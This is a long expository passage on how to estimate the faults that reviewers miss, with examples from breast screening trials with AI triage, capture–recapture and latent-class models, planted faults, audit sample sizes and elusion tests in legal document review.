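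Some proposals go further and leave low-risk images to the AI. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a retrospective study of 30,724 Norwegian examinations, in which triage could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. Going from two readers to one for every woman saves at most half of the readings, so a 70% saving means that many images would have no human reader. The researchers could calculate the 2.7% only because radiologists had read all the examinations. A programme that adopted this kind of triage would stop producing the readings needed to repeat the calculation.

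### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence that AI can support screening without a second reader for every woman comes from the MASAI trial in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reports the trial's main results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading without AI or to AI-supported screening, and later excluded 19 from the analysis. The AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read a woman's images and helped them detect suspicious areas.

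| | With AI support | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI support if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% above that of double reading. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a range of uncertainty from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI support met this standard. The reduction could easily be due to chance. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a range from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. Radiologists also had fewer images to read, because many women needed only one reader.

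The difference in sensitivity is larger and less likely to be due to chance, but it comes mainly from finding more cancers at screening and much less from having fewer interval cancers. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference of 11. Together with the sensitivity figures, they imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76.

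Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, yet by the end of follow-up doctors had diagnosed about 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Chance may account for part of this gap. The rest would be cancers that AI-supported screening found more than two years before they would have caused symptoms, and some that would never have caused any. The latter raise the same worry about overdiagnosis as the extra cancers in the Dutch study. More encouragingly, sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for cancers still confined to where they began, which are more often harmless. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers, 38 against 48, though the researchers did not test whether chance could explain that difference.

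All of these comparisons required a group of women whose images radiologists read without AI. If the Swedish centres had given AI support to everyone, they would have known that 1.55 women per 1,000 developed an interval cancer, but not whether that rate was higher or lower than it would have been with unaided double reading. The control group was in effect an unassisted audit sample containing half of the items, and years of medical records helped supply the reference standard.

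AI support may still have caused some misses, even though the average was better. For some of the 82 women with interval cancers in the AI group, the AI may have rated the mammogram as low risk and a single radiologist then passed it, when two unaided radiologists would have recalled the woman. We can't tell from the trial's totals whether there were many such cases or none.

The trial data could narrow the possibilities. Pairs of radiologists could read the 82 women's original mammograms without AI, mixed with many normal ones so that they didn't expect cancer in every case. If most pairs recalled a woman whom the trial had passed, AI support probably caused that miss. The women with low AI ratings and only one reader are worth reviewing first. The review would also help separate the effects of the AI's two roles. A cancer that a second unaided reader would have caught points to a fault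 in the triage, while one that the original reader would have caught without AI points to automation bias.

### The British trial of 2026

A much larger British trial, EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), started on 23 November 2026 and will test the AI as a second reader and as a triage tool in separate groups. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), lists a planned enrolment of 660,000 women at about 30 centres, divided equally among three groups.

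| Group | Who looks at the images | Can the reader see the AI's verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard screening | Two people | There is no AI |
| AI as second reader | One person, then the AI | Not at first, because the AI comes afterwards |
| AI triage | The AI, then one person if it rates the risk low or two if high | Yes |

In all three groups, human arbitrators settle disagreements. In the triage group, images with a very high AI rating go to arbitration whatever the readers decide. Two readers therefore cannot dismiss these images on their own, although the arbitrators still can.

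The trial randomises whole clinic days, so all women who attend a centre on the same day are in the same group. With about 30 centres and more than two years of clinics, differences between days should largely even out, and the planned analysis accounts for similarities among women screened on the same day. Women don't learn which group they are in, according to the University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026), but the readers will almost certainly notice whether they have an AI rating.

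Each centre runs all three groups, and the same radiologists can read with and without AI, so differences in skill between centres won't distort the result. But the radiologists in the standard group will also be getting used to AI on other days. If that makes them less attentive when they work without it, as may have happened to the Polish endoscopists, the AI will look better by comparison. Records from before the trial could help detect such a decline.

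EDITH could also help test Coolen and colleagues' warning about readers who know that somebody will check their work. In the standard group, a second person reads after the first reader, while in one of the AI groups the AI does. If the radiologists know which arrangement applies that day, comparing their first verdicts would show whether they search less carefully when an AI reads after them. The researchers already plan to study how reader behaviour varies with the AI product, the reader's experience and the time spent on the task.

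The first results will show more about cancers found than about cancers missed. The main measures are the numbers of cancers detected and women recalled. The researchers will look for at least one additional cancer per 1,000 women and accept up to two additional recalls per 1,000. They will analyse these figures before they have complete data on interval cancers, which take three years to collect. An AI that found many slow-growing cancers but caused readers to miss a few dangerous ones could therefore do well in the early analysis.

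In *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (2026), a Xinhua report on the University of Cambridge's launch statement, Zhang writes that the health service will change its procedures only if AI-assisted reading proves as safe and effective as current practice. If it then adopts AI for everyone, it will lose the standard group, and the trial's results will gradually become out of date. The researchers plan to develop a method for monitoring AI after a national rollout. Having two people continue to read a small random share of women's images without AI would preserve the comparison with standard reading, but it would use some of the reading time that the AI was meant to save.

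## Estimating the faults that both reviewers missed

Even when two people read every mammogram without AI, their verdicts don't show which cancers both missed. But the overlap between the faults that each reviewer finds gives some information about the faults that both miss.

### Why agreement can't reveal joint misses

Suppose reviewers A and B judge the same 1,000 items blind. Both report a fault in 40 items, A alone in 4, B alone in another 4, and neither in the remaining 952. They agree on 99.2% of items. Much of that agreement would happen anyway, because both pass nearly everything, so researchers often report *Cohen's kappa*, which discounts agreement by chance:

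kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two reviewers would agree if each reported faults at their usual rate but picked the items at random. Here it is 91.6%, which gives a kappa of about 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

If the 952 items that both passed contain another 40 faults, each reviewer has missed 44 of the 88 faults, but kappa is still 0.90. The calculation uses only the reviewers' verdicts, so the number of faults they both missed can't affect it. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on data labelling in education, makes the same point about annotators who agree perfectly because they share a misconception.

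Kappa also depends on how common faults are, even if the reviewers' sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Walter and Irwig (1988) warn in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* that it tends to be lower when the thing sought is very rare or very common. For example, two reviewers with a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 96% and independent errors would have a kappa of 0.59 if half of the items had faults, and 0.38 if 5% did.

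A good kappa can hide shared errors, as a recent evaluation of language models shows. In *CulturalRiddles*, Nguyen, Hu and colleagues (2026) had two AI judges mark models' answers to riddles in dozens of languages. Each judge agreed with native speakers on whether an answer was correct about as well as native speakers agreed with each other (kappa was about 0.8 in both cases). Yet the two judges shared about two-thirds of their errors. Both accepted 9% of the answers by one leading model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, that native speakers had rejected. Nguyen and colleagues could measure these shared errors only because people had marked the same answers. When no person had marked an answer, they accepted any score the two judges agreed on, so shared errors would have gone into the results undetected.

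### Estimating the total from the overlap

The mathematician George Pólya proposed a way to estimate the errors that two proofreaders leave in a text, which Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, sets out and proves. Let the first reviewer find n1 faults and the second n2, with m faults found by both. The second reviewer has then found a share m / n1 of the first reviewer's faults. If those are a fair sample of all the faults, the second reviewer has found the same share of the unknown total:

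n2 / total = m / n1, so total = n1 × n2 / m

Suppose each reviewer finds 40 faults, 32 of them the same. The second found 32 of the first one's 40, or 80%, so the second reviewer's 40 finds should be 80% of the total, which makes 50. Together they found 48, so 2 are left. Subtracting the known faults from the total gives a shorter formula for these:

missed by both = (found only by the first × found only by the second) / found by both

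Here the estimate is 8 × 8 / 32 = 2. The method is called *capture–recapture* because biologists use the same reasoning to count fish. They mark and release one catch, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

Klazar shows that the estimate becomes proportionally more accurate as the number of errors grows, if each proofreader is as likely to notice one error as another and does so independently of the other proofreader. With 1,000 errors and two proofreaders who each catch 80%, the estimate would typically be off by about 8.

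Real reviews can violate these conditions. Every reported fault must be real, so someone has to check the reports. If each reviewer in the example also raised 10 false alarms on different items that nobody removed, the estimated total would rise from 50 to 78. When both reviewers report the same item, they must also have found the same fault in it. Two radiologists may recall the same woman because of different spots, only one of which is cancer. Most importantly, the reviewers' errors must be independent, which blinding alone doesn't guarantee.

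The organisation also needs to have kept the three counts that *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) lists: defects found only by the first inspector, only by the second, and by both.

When the overlap is small, one fault more or less changes the estimate a lot, and on average the simple formula comes out too high. The statistician Douglas Chapman's correction reduces this bias:

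total = (n1 + 1) × (n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

If the reviewers find 8 and 6 faults with 3 in common, Chapman's formula lowers the estimate from 16 to about 15. If they have none in common, the simple formula requires dividing by zero, while Chapman's gives 62, though that figure deserves little trust. In the example with 40 finds each, the correction changes almost nothing. It adjusts for small numbers but doesn't account for errors that aren't independent.

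### A test on Norwegian breast screening

Norway's breast screening programme allows a test of such estimates, because two radiologists score every mammogram independently and a national registry records the cancers that appear later. Each radiologist gives a score from 1 (normal) to 5. If either gives 2 or more, a consensus meeting decides whether to recall the woman.

Hofvind, Geller and colleagues (2009), in *Screening-detected breast cancers*, analysed 1,033,870 screenings that found 5,611 cancers. In 1,326 of these cases, only one radiologist gave a score of 2 or more. Suppose each reader alone flagged half of these (663), and both flagged the other 4,285 cancers. The estimated number that both missed is then 663 × 663 / 4,285, or about 103. Any other split would give a lower figure, because the product is largest when the two numbers are equal. On this estimate, the two readers together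 missed less than 2% of the cancers they could have found.

Doctors later found 117 interval cancers in women whom the consensus meetings had decided not to recall. These were 6.5% of all interval cancers, so the total was about 1,800. That is far more than 103, but the two numbers can't be compared directly because many interval cancers are not visible on the earlier mammogram.

*True and missed interval cancer in organized mammographic screening* (2021) reports the share of interval cancers that were visible on earlier mammograms. Panels of five radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 1,010 Norwegian women with interval cancer.

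| What the panel found | Share of interval cancers |
|---|---|
| Nothing visible on the earlier mammogram | 35% |
| Not visible on a mammogram even at diagnosis | 13% |
| Minor or non-specific signs | 28% |
| Obvious signs ("missed") | 24% |

If 24% of the 1,800 interval cancers had shown obvious signs, that would be about 430. *Breast cancer missed at screening; hindsight or mistakes?* (Hovda, Larsen and colleagues, 2023) reports that at least one of the original readers had flagged 21% of the missed interval cancers. If the same share applied here, neither reader would have flagged about 340 of the 430, more than three times the estimate of 103.

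Hindsight inflates the 340, because the panels could see the later images, which showed them where to look. Reviewers who don't know where the cancer appeared classify fewer cancers as missed. *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* cites two blind reviews, one in Wales that put the share missed at 18% and one in Italy that put it at 22%. Using 18% instead of 24% lowers the estimate to about 250, which still leaves a large gap. Another weakness is that the panels reviewed digital images, while the screenings behind the 103 mostly used film.

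*Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) removes that weakness with digital mammograms from 487,118 Norwegian women. Both readers flagged 2,327 of the cancers found at screening, and only one reader flagged another 697, so the formula estimates that both missed about 52. Among women whom both readers had passed, doctors later found 735 cancers between screening rounds and another 1,650 at the next round.

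Some of the next-round cancers had also been visible earlier. *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer* describes a similar Norwegian review, which classed 22% of 1,225 cancers found at screening as missed at the previous round. Combining the two reviews with the original readers' scores suggests that, among the cancers both readers had passed, about 22% of the interval cancers and 18% of the next-round cancers were obvious in hindsight. That makes about 450 cancers missed by both readers, more than eight times the formula's estimate of 52.

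The consensus meetings could explain only part of the difference. They dismissed 394 cases in which doctors found a cancer within about two years, and the calculation so far doesn't credit the readers with flagging them. Counting all 394 as finds raises the estimate only to about 113.

*Audit of screening-detected breast cancers with discordant interpretations on double-read screening mammography* (Batohi, Rahim and colleagues, 2013) gives the actual split between readers in a British audit. Of 670 cancers, 57 were identified by only one reader. The second reader found 39 of these (69%) and the first found 18. The formula then gives 39 × 18 / 613, or about one missed cancer in two years. At the national rate of three interval cancers for every nine found by screening, about 220 interval cancers would have followed. Most readers would have spotted roughly 16 of them on the earlier mammogram,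 going by the 7% in the English monitoring guidance.

In the Netherlands, extra readers found some of the joint misses directly. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009), two radiographers, the staff who take the images, read 106,093 mammograms before two radiologists did. The radiographers flagged 64 cancers that the radiologists passed. Radiologists found 36 of these when they reviewed what the radiographers had flagged, and the other 28 were found only later, as interval cancers or at the next screening round. The second radiologist had added 37 cancers to the first one's 492. If the first had found about 37 that the second overlooked, the formula would have predicted 3 joint misses. However, the second radiologist could have seen the first one's opinion, and copying it would increase the overlap and lower the estimate.

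### Why hard faults pull the estimate down

All of these estimates are too low, most likely because some cancers are hard for everyone to see. The formula treats the faults the first reviewer found as a fair sample of all faults, but they include too many easy ones. The second reviewer catches a larger share of them than of faults in general, so the formula overestimates the second reviewer's detection rate and underestimates the total number of faults.

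In the earlier example with equal numbers of obvious and subtle faults, the second reviewer finds 80% of all faults but 83% of those the first reviewer found. Both reviewers miss 250 of the 4,000 faults, but the formula gives 114. Applying the formula separately to obvious and subtle faults would give the right answer, if the evaluator could sort the known faults that way. Faults that neither reviewer could ever find don't enter any of the three counts, so even thousands of them wouldn't change the estimate.

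A shared AI assistant makes the problem worse. The earlier example of an assistant that overlooks 200 of 1,000 faults gives these results:

| Reviewers | Faults missed by both | Capture–recapture estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Two unaided | 50 | 35 |
| One assisted, one unaided | 60 | 30 |
| Two using the same assistant | 80 | 21 |

The estimates rank the three arrangements in the wrong order. An organisation that relied on them would conclude that giving both reviewers the assistant was safest, when it is the worst of the three.

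Capture–recapture can still be useful as a minimum. If every reported fault is real and the reviewers tend to miss the same things, the true number of joint misses is probably higher than the estimate. A high estimate is therefore a warning, but the reviewers may have missed many faults even when the estimate is low. The formula will instead overstate joint misses if one reviewer concentrates on dates and the other on quotations, because they will find few of the same faults.

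### Adding more reviewers

With three or more reviewers, a *latent-class model* can estimate the prevalence of faults and each reviewer's sensitivity and specificity, as well as the number of missed faults. It treats each item's true class, faulty or sound, as hidden ("latent") and makes these estimates from the pattern of verdicts, without a reference standard.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced a widely used version for medical records. The calculation can start by treating the majority verdict on each item as the truth. It scores every reviewer against these provisional answers, then uses the scores to estimate how likely each item is to be faulty, giving more weight to reviewers who seem more accurate. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing much.

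Walter and Irwig applied such a model to chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers. Three radiologists had independently looked for thickening of the lining around the lungs. All three saw it in 34 men, none saw it in 1,513, and they disagreed about the other 145. The model estimated that 5.4% of the men, or about 91, had the thickening, and that the radiologists missed 24%, 36% and 25% of these cases. If their errors were independent, all three would have missed only about 2 of the 91.

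Estimating all the unknowns takes at least three reviewers. Two reviewers produce four counts (both report, only the first, only the second, neither). The counts must add up to the number of items, so only three are independent, but there are five unknowns (prevalence and two error rates for each reviewer). Three reviewers produce seven independent counts for seven unknowns. Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two reviewers or tests are enough if they judge two groups with different prevalence, such as two populations tested for tuberculosis, and their error rates are the same in both groups. There are then six independent counts for six unknowns.

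These models usually assume independent errors too, and they are biased in the same direction as capture–recapture when that assumption is wrong. Reviewers who make the same mistakes agree more often, so the model overestimates their accuracy. It can also assign high error rates to the wrong reviewer. The second X-ray reader had the highest estimated error rates, but Walter and Irwig point out that the same data could arise if the first and third readers shared errors. The data provide exactly seven pieces of information for seven unknowns, so they can't be used to test which explanation is right.

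Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated five medical tests on 500 patients, 1,000 times for each of several scenarios. When the tests' errors were correlated, models that assumed independence gave biased estimates of sensitivity and specificity, and their ranges of uncertainty too often excluded the true value. Keddie and colleagues recommend allowing for correlation even when researchers aren't sure there is any, since doing so reduced precision only slightly in their simulations. But they had five tests, and knew that one was independent of the others. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021) explain in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* that with fewer tests, adding terms for correlation can leave more unknowns than the data can be used to estimate.

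Asking an AI judge the same question several times is not a substitute for adding reviewers. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found strong correlations between a model's repeated answers about the same item. A standard latent-class model that treated those answers as independent gave biased estimates and understated their uncertainty.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove a more general limit. If the errors of a panel of language models can depend on each other in any way, the panel's verdicts alone are compatible with every prevalence of faults from 0 to 100%, however many models or prompts are used. This is because the models might give the same pattern of verdicts on faulty items as on sound ones.

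What does help is outside evidence about accuracy. If an evaluator has established minimum values for a panel's sensitivity and specificity, Chen and colleagues show that prevalence must lie in this range:

(share flagged + specificity − 1) / specificity ≤ prevalence ≤ share flagged / sensitivity

Suppose a panel flags 10% of items, and checks against known answers show a sensitivity of at least 80% and a specificity of at least 95%. Prevalence is then between 5.3% and 12.5%, however strongly the models' errors are correlated. The known answers must come from outside the panel.

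### Waiting for the truth

Later events can supply known answers. Norwegian law requires hospitals, laboratories and doctors to report every cancer to the national registry, so its record of interval cancers is almost complete. Follow-up of this kind doesn't depend on what the original readers noticed, so it could show that the capture–recapture estimate had failed.

It is slow, however, and can't by itself distinguish a fault that reviewers missed from one that wasn't there yet. To tell them apart, someone has to look at the old items again, and the result depends on how they do it and which cases they include. *Survival among women diagnosed with screen-detected or interval breast cancer* (Tsuruda, Hovda and colleagues, 2020) reports the share of missed interval cancers from the same Norwegian review as 28% instead of 24%, mainly because it leaves out cancers that were invisible even at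 diagnosis.

Many kinds of work have no equivalent of a cancer registry. A customer who relies on a wrong date in a chatbot's answer may complain, but most customers won't notice such errors, and the ones they do notice will tend to be conspicuous. An evaluator who waited for complaints would therefore learn least about the subtle errors that both reviewers are most likely to miss.

### Planting known faults

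The other way to get known answers is to plant faults. Airport security does this with software that inserts images of weapons or explosives into X-rays of passengers' bags, then records whether the screener reports them. An organisation could do the same with chatbot answers, provided it removes the planted items before they reach a customer.

An evaluator can plant known faults to estimate how many faults both reviewers missed, without assuming that the reviewers miss faults independently. Suppose the evaluator plants 100 faults and the reviewers find 90 between them. Their joint miss rate is then about 10%, whatever the reason they missed the same ones. If they also found 180 real faults between them, there were probably about 200, so about 20 remain. This works only if the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones.

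The Italian blind review shows how much that choice matters. Three expert radiologists read the earlier mammograms of 130 women who later developed interval cancer, mixed in with normal mammograms. Of the cancers, 55% were flagged by none of the three, 24% by one, and 22% by more than one. These figures understate how well the radiologists detect cancer in general, because all 130 cancers had already got past the original readers, and many had probably not been visible at all. A test made up of cancers found at screening would overstate it, because somebody had already seen every one of them.

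People may also behave differently in a test. Duijm and colleagues caution that sets of test mammograms may not represent real screening. In the earlier study with an unusually high share of cancers, readers found more cancers and raised more false alarms than the original screening had. Mixing a few planted items into ordinary work avoids much of this problem, as long as reviewers can't tell which items are planted.

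With AI assistance, planted faults must also be as hard for the assistant to catch as real ones. If an evaluator changes a correct date to a random one, the assistant may easily catch the error and point it out to both reviewers. A real error that the assistant misses, like the wrong treaty date, would get past all three. The planted set should therefore include errors that this assistant has missed before. Follow-up and unassisted reviews can supply some of these, but not the errors that nobody has noticed.

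## How large an audit sample must be

The size of an audit sample depends on how rare faults are and what the evaluator wants to know. Unlike in a test with planted faults, the evaluator can't choose how many faults the sample contains. If an audit of 299 passed items finds no faults, that is enough to show that fewer than 1% of all passed items contain one. Measuring the reviewers' sensitivity often takes thousands of items, and finding out whether an assistant has lowered it can take tens of thousands.

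### When the audit finds nothing

Suppose exactly 1% of the items that reviewers passed contain a fault. A randomly chosen item is then sound with probability 0.99, and n randomly chosen items are all sound with probability 0.99 multiplied by itself n times. At n = 299 this drops below 5%. If an evaluator examines 299 passed items and finds no fault, then either the fault rate is below 1% or something has happened that had less than a one-in-twenty chance. Statisticians call this 95% confidence. For any limit p, the number of items is

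n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

At 95% confidence, an error limit of 0.1% requires a sample of 2,995 items. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) gives the same figure for checking how often a detector of AI-written text raises false alarms. For 99% confidence, replacing 0.05 with 0.01 in the formula raises the sample size for a 1% limit from 299 items to 459.

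If a sample of n items contains no faults, the fault rate is probably below 3/n. This shortcut is called the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. But the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 operations in the largest series and 12 in 100 in the smallest.

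These limits are worst cases and are easy to misuse as estimates. If two teams have clean audits of 300 and 3,000 items, their limits are 1% and 0.1%, but nothing suggests that the first team is worse. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that deliberately cautious figures can backfire when people use them in later decisions. They would rather combine the audit result with what the evaluator already knows about the fault rate.

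Very small audits can reliably detect only common faults. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checking whether people understand the research that AI does for them. It calculates that if a quarter of the work would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of catching at least one failure. If only 1% would fail, the chance is about 16%.

A zero-fault audit also often fails good reviewers. If the true fault rate is 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, a sample of 299 will contain at least one fault 78% of the time. The evaluator can make the test fairer by taking a larger sample and allowing a fault or two, as long as they decide this beforehand. Each plan in this table gives 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

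| Faults allowed | Items needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

Sizes in between are wasteful. A single fault fails an audit of 400 items, just as it fails an audit of 299, so the larger audit takes more work and is harder to pass. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes the same effect in legal document review, where choosing the sample size carefully can save money when samples are small.

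The formula assumes that the sample is a small part of a large pool. In a small pool, each sound item that the auditor examines leaves fewer places for a fault to be. With N passed items, of which D would be faulty at the limit, a close approximation is

n = (1 − 0.05^(1/D)) × (N − (D − 1)/2)

For a limit of 1%, this gives 294 items from a pool of 10,000, 258 from a pool of 1,000 and 95 from a pool of 100. A Nippon Foundation form for rechecking negative laboratory slides uses a simpler correction, n × N / (n + N), which would reduce 299 to 230 in a pool of 1,000. That is slightly too few for a zero-fault audit, because the chance of missing a 1% fault rate would rise to about 7%.

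### Auditors who miss faults

The calculation so far assumes that the auditor spots every fault in the sample. If the auditor catches only 60% of faults, a true rate of 1% looks like 0.6%, and a clean audit needs 498 items instead of 299. Dividing the original sample size by the auditor's sensitivity (0.6 here) gives almost exactly the right answer. That sensitivity is hard to know, since the auditor may be no better than the reviewers.

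Laboratories that examine cervical smears have dealt with this problem for decades. CDC's *Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories* explains how they estimate their miss rate by rescreening a random sample of the slides they first called negative. In its example, a laboratory finds 20 abnormal slides among 1,000, and rescreening the other 980 turns up 5 more. The laboratory therefore missed 5 of the 25 abnormal slides, or 20%.

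But rescreeners also miss abnormal cells. Gill (2012), in *Automated Cytology Workload*, a submission to a federal advisory committee, points out that worse rescreening makes the original screening look better. He gives three combinations of screening and rescreening accuracy that all produce an apparent miss rate of roughly 5%. They are shown below, calculated with CDC's method.

| True share missed at first screening | Share of those found on rescreening | Apparent miss rate |
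|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 25% | 5.9% |
| 30% | 12.5% | 5.1% |

A larger sample doesn't help here, because it only measures the wrong figure more precisely. Gill adds that laboratories have little incentive to rescreen well. Planted faults can provide a separate estimate of how many faults the auditors catch.

### The elusion test

American lawyers have argued at length about clean samples. In a large lawsuit, each side must hand over the documents relevant to the other's requests, which may be among millions. It searches by keyword or with software and leaves the rest unread. These unread documents are the *null set*, and the share of them that is relevant is the *elusion* rate. In an *elusion test*, people read a random sample of the null set to estimate the elusion rate. A relevant document in the null set corresponds to a fault in a passed item.

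In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt* (2018), a federal court in Illinois considered whether a drug company had to run such a test after a keyword search. The company objected to the cost but offered no evidence of what it would be. The court found the test reasonable and proportionate, with a sample size based on 95% confidence and a 2% margin of error.

That specification requires about 2,400 documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) gives the figure as 2,399 and describes the field's "odd fixation" on it. Under one stopping rule, reviewers read 2,399 documents plus 1.2 for every relevant one they find.

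The 2% margin assumes the hardest case for estimation, in which half of the documents are relevant. The test is much more precise in a null set where hardly any are. If a sample of 2,400 contains no relevant documents, it rules out an elusion rate above about 0.125%. But in a null set of a million documents, that rate would still leave 1,250 relevant ones behind. If the search had found 2,000, it could have missed 38% of the total.

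Lawyers use *recall* to mean sensitivity, the share of relevant documents found. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticizes people for quoting a sample's margin of error as if it applied to recall. It argues that the margin for recall is several times wider with samples of 385 or even 2,400 documents, so these samples may reveal a major failure but can't guarantee success.

*There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, gives an example of the range that can result. Reviewers find 3 relevant documents in an elusion sample of 1,078. The elusion rate is then between 0.06% and 0.81%, so they missed between 60 and 810 relevant documents. Since they had found about 4,000, their recall is between 83% and 99%.

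The same thing happens when a model does the filtering. *TensorBound* (2026), a study of failures in the software that runs AI models, used a model to help filter a collection of problem reports. People then checked 600 of the excluded reports without seeing the model's decisions or one another's labels, and found 4 that should have stayed in. So 99.3% of the checked exclusions were correct, above the study's standard of 95%. But 4 in 600 implies about 45 wrongly excluded reports across the whole collection, and the filter had kept only 264 that people confirmed as relevant. By that estimate, it had lost about 15% of the relevant reports. Given the study's range of uncertainty, it could have lost as many as about 99, or 27%.

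Elusion samples can also mislead when an evaluator uses them alone to calculate recall. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* reports a 2024 comparison in which this method put recall at 94%, while a sample that also covered the other documents put it at 65%. In another case the figures were 91% and 55%. Such a gap can arise when the evaluator assumes that every document the reviewers selected is relevant, because false positives are then counted as relevant documents found.

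Courts don't always require the test. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) describes a June 2026 ruling in a case against LinkedIn, where a generative AI was making the final decisions about which documents were relevant. The court denied the plaintiffs' request for LinkedIn's elusion estimates because LinkedIn had already disclosed that people were checking samples and the plaintiffs hadn't identified a specific deficiency. Identifying one is difficult because the other side can't see the missing documents. Two days later another judge in the same district ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of training documents that reviewers had marked as not relevant.

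There is also no agreed standard for passing. In *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues (2026) write that federal courts have rarely defined a successful search in terms general enough for others to use. Three of the five authors work for Relativity, which makes the software LinkedIn used. In practice, when parties find relevant documents in a sample, they tend to start another argument. In a case on FindLaw, the company Deal Genius found two relevant documents in its sample, handed them over and refused to search the null set any further. An evaluator can avoid this by writing down in advance how many faults will trigger a wider search.

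### How precisely an audit measures sensitivity

A low fault rate among passed items may only mean that faults are rare. To estimate what share of faults the reviewers catch, the evaluator needs a sample with enough faulty items, because sound items provide no information about that share.

Suppose an organisation has 20,000 items, 1% of them faulty, and reviewers judge a random 10% without the assistant. Those 2,000 items include only about 20 faults. If the reviewers report 16 of the 20, their measured sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 58% to 92%. The audit therefore can't distinguish reviewers who miss one fault in twelve from reviewers who miss two in five. The evaluator also needs a reference standard for all 2,000 items.

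A formula by the statistician Buderer, which *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* sets out, gives the number of items needed:

n = 1.96² × S × (1 − S) / (L² × prevalence)

S is the expected sensitivity and L is the margin of error the evaluator will accept. For an expected sensitivity of 80%, the results are:

| Prevalence | Items for a margin of ±10 points | Items for a margin of ±5 points |
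|---|---|---|
| 10% | 615 | 2,460 |
| 5% | 1,230 | 4,920 |
| 1% | 6,150 | 24,600 |

Halving the margin of error quadruples the required sample. Measuring specificity takes a much smaller sample than measuring sensitivity because most items are sound. For a trial of a test for respiratory infections, *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* assumed a prevalence of 10% and set margins of 5 percentage points. By Buderer's formula, this takes 1,383 people for sensitivity and 82 for specificity.

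The 10% was an average over all the infections in the test. Some were much rarer, so the researchers had to add stored and artificial specimens of those. Similarly, a sample of chatbot answers audited for wrong dates, false quotations and dangerous advice together may contain enough faults overall but almost none of the kind that matters most.

Legal guidance calls for larger samples when relevant documents are rarer. The Future Society/IEEE's *Model Protocol of Electronically Stored Information (ESI)*, a 2023 guide, recommends sampling 2,230 of the documents that reviewers rejected if at least 10% of all documents are relevant, 5,080 if 3–5% are, and 12,050 if fewer than 1% are. It allows less precise estimates as relevant documents become rarer, because the samples would otherwise be impractically large. Even with 12,050 documents, the margin on recall exceeds 10 points in half of the outcomes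 it considers.

Tests of individual reviewers are often far too short. An American test for people who read cervical smears used ten slides and a pass mark of 90%. According to CAP Today's *On cytology PT, CAP enlightens CMS*, someone whose true score is 80% will pass it 38% of the time. With a hundred slides, the chance would be below 1%.

### Detecting a fall in sensitivity

Comparing assisted with unaided reviewers is harder still, because both figures are uncertain. Suppose unaided reviewers catch 80% of faults and the assistant lowers this to 70%. The evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall, which statisticians call a *power* of 80%, and no more than a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of faulty items in each group is then

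n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [S1 × (1 − S1) + S2 × (1 − S2)] / (S1 − S2)²

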